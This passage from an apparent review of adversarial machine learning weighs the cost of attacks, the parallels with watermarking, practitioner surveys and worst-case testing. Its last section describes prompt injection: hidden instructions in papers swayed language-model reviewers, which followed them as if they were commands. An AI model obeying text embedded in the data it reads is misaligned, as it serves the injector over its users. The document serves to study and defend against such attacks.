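The result depends heavily on the assumption that all errors cost the same. If a successful attack costs 100 times as much as an ordinary error, the same comparison justifies a loss of up to 48 points. Raff and colleagues acknowledge that costs can differ this much, for example when a fraudster moves a loan abroad. Their advice therefore suits a company that faces few attacks and small losses, but a bank would have to use its own figures.

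They also reviewed eight well-known cases that others had described as real-world attacks, and found that measures around the model would have dealt with most of them. Such measures include making users register with a credit card, adding hand-written rules, and retraining the model every few months so that old attacks stop working. They considered robust models most useful after a break-in has exposed the model or its data, and when the model runs on customers' machines, where attackers can take it apart.

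### The same problem in digital watermarking

The Braunschweig group approached the question by comparing adversarial machine learning with digital watermarking, where people trying to remove hidden marks had for years attacked the detectors that look for them. "Forgotten Siblings" (2018), by Quiring, Arp and Rieck, matches the attacks and defences of the two fields. An earlier version appeared as "Fraternal Twins" (2017).

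| Machine learning | Digital watermarking |
|---|---|
| A classifier separates two classes | A detector separates marked from unmarked signals |
| An adversarial example changes the predicted class | An oracle attack uses the detector's answers to remove the mark |
| Model extraction reconstructs a model from its answers | Watermark estimation reconstructs the hidden mark |

Attackers of watermarks and of machine learning models both look for the boundary between two answers, so a defence from one field can work in the other. The team applied a "stateful" defence from watermarking, one that takes earlier queries into account, to decision trees, and it effectively hindered attackers from copying the trees through queries. A defence from machine learning also protected watermarks against oracle attacks. The stateful defence leaves the model unchanged and monitors how people use it, which is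 the kind of protection Raff and colleagues favour.

Quiring's thesis, *On the Security of Machine Learning Beyond the Feature Space* (2021), combined this work with the Braunschweig attacks on code attribution and image scaling. Quiring argues that most research has dealt only with the feature space, so its consequences for real systems remain unclear. The image-scaling attack meets the realism critique better than the code attribution attack, because it requires much less information about the classifier than forging a programmer's style does.

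### What companies have noticed

Surveys confirm that practitioners worry less about these attacks than researchers do. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020), based on interviews with 28 organisations, found that most lacked the means to protect their models, detect attacks or respond to them. Raff and colleagues report that only six of the organisations were ready to assign staff to building robust models. Anderson's *The Practical Divide between Adversarial ML Research and Security Practice* (2021) contrasted more than 2,300 research papers in six years with a survey in which almost 90 percent of companies and government bodies said they were not equipped to protect their models.

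In *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022) asked 139 practitioners which attacks they had encountered and which they feared. None of the company characteristics they recorded predicted whether a company would face threats. Companies that had faced attacks or expected to be targets had more defences in place. In *Towards more Practical Threat Models in AI Security*, Grosse (2024) reports that practitioners who considered evasion irrelevant said they controlled access to their data, the attack did not apply to their use, or they doubted anyone would try it.

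These answers are better evidence of priorities than of how often attacks happen, because a company that can't detect attacks won't report any. Incident records are also incomplete, because companies rarely publish the details. In *When Your AI Becomes a Target*, Grosse and colleagues combined earlier reports with new ones and still had only 32 cases. Many happened because someone had ignored established security or privacy practices, which supports the claim that attackers often don't need a sophisticated method.

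### Why test the worst case?

Tests with a powerful attacker have shown that many defences don't work. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defences accepted at a leading machine-learning conference and got around seven. Those seven had mainly made the gradient useless. If a defence rounds its inputs, for example, a tiny change usually has no effect, so the gradient is zero and an attacker who relies on it is stopped. But inputs that fool the model are still nearby, and the defence does little to stop an attacker from finding them by guessing.

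*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) responds to the objection that real attackers don't compute gradients. It suggests that an attacker could try random changes and keep whichever works best. The gradient mainly saves effort by showing which parts of the file matter, so it can be a quick way to find weaknesses that others could find more slowly without it.

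Another argument is that secrecy is a poor safeguard. The nineteenth-century cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs held that a cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything except the key. The comparison is imperfect because a model has no small secret that can be replaced as quickly as a stolen key. Still, secrets can leak, as when outsiders reverse-engineered the antivirus product Cylance and found the list it used to recognise trusted files. They inserted text from that list into malware, which the detector then classified as harmless. Raff and colleagues accept that a robust model was one of the few workable remedies.

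Attacks may also become cheap once someone publishes the method and the code. Berlin's remark about costs makes this plausible, since a free tool would save attackers the most expensive step. The Cylance case supports it only in part. Raff and colleagues describe that attack as a rediscovery of the "good word" attack on spam filters, which Lowd and Meek had studied in 2005. The people who found it therefore did not need the 2005 paper, but a vendor who knew the paper could have tested for the weakness.

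Some reasons for studying robustness have nothing to do with attackers. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) treats robustness as a measure of progress, because a network that beats people on ordinary images can do no better than guessing after small changes to them. Gilmer and colleagues do not object to this, and criticise only researchers who claim to improve security.

*Dos and Don'ts* recommends testing with full knowledge of the model where possible. Pierazzi co-wrote both that paper and *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, and the two are compatible. If an attacker with full knowledge breaks a defence, the claim that it withstands such attackers is false, regardless of what criminals currently do. But the success rate in such a test is weak evidence of how often a company will suffer the attack, and researchers who present the attack as a practical danger still need evidence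 that someone would use it.

### Attacks on language models

Some of the critics' assumptions fit language models badly, because anyone can query a public chatbot and download the weights of many other models. But robustness researchers are also dissatisfied with the newer work on language models. Rando, Zhang and colleagues, including Carlini, argue in *Position* (2025) that attacks on language models are harder to define, defend against and evaluate than attacks on image classifiers.

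An attack on an image classifier succeeds if it changes the predicted class while keeping the change to the image within a fixed limit. For a language model, the attacker often wants "harmful" text, which has no exact definition, and can write any prompt. Text also consists of separate symbols, so an attacker can't change a word by 1 percent, and gradients help much less. Researchers often use another language model to judge whether an attack succeeded, but that model can also make mistakes or be fooled. Companies also change their models without notice, which makes tests hard to repeat.

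Researchers who study language models have thus largely adopted the realistic, unlimited attacker that Gilmer and colleagues asked for, and have lost an easy way to compare results. Rando and colleagues argue that researchers who can't solve small, exact problems have little hope of solving vague ones. This is their answer to the view that the change is progress because the field is finally working on real problems. They want each paper to state whether it aims to expose a real danger or to advance understanding, and they recommend well-defined problems for the latter. They support their case with examples from six research areas but no new experiments.

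They also question how far companies should rely on layers of protection around a model. These layers protect users, but outsiders can't test them properly if the company keeps them secret. Newer models may resist typical attacks better but still be vulnerable to the worst ones, and only rigorous tests can show whether they are.

The evidence from 2025 and 2026 supports some of the critics' claims better than others. Rando and colleagues report that the best attacks on language models often come from human experts rather than optimisation. The scientists who hid instructions in their papers to get good reviews from language models were real attackers with something to gain, and they needed only a few lines of text. Trail of Bits also used no gradients in its 2025 image-scaling attack on Google's products, but this was a demonstration by a security company.

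In both cases, however, the weak point was the model itself, which followed instructions it should have treated as data. It is also more realistic than it used to be to assume that attackers have full knowledge of a model, since they can prepare on models with public weights. Chen and colleagues did this before they attacked commercial voice agents.
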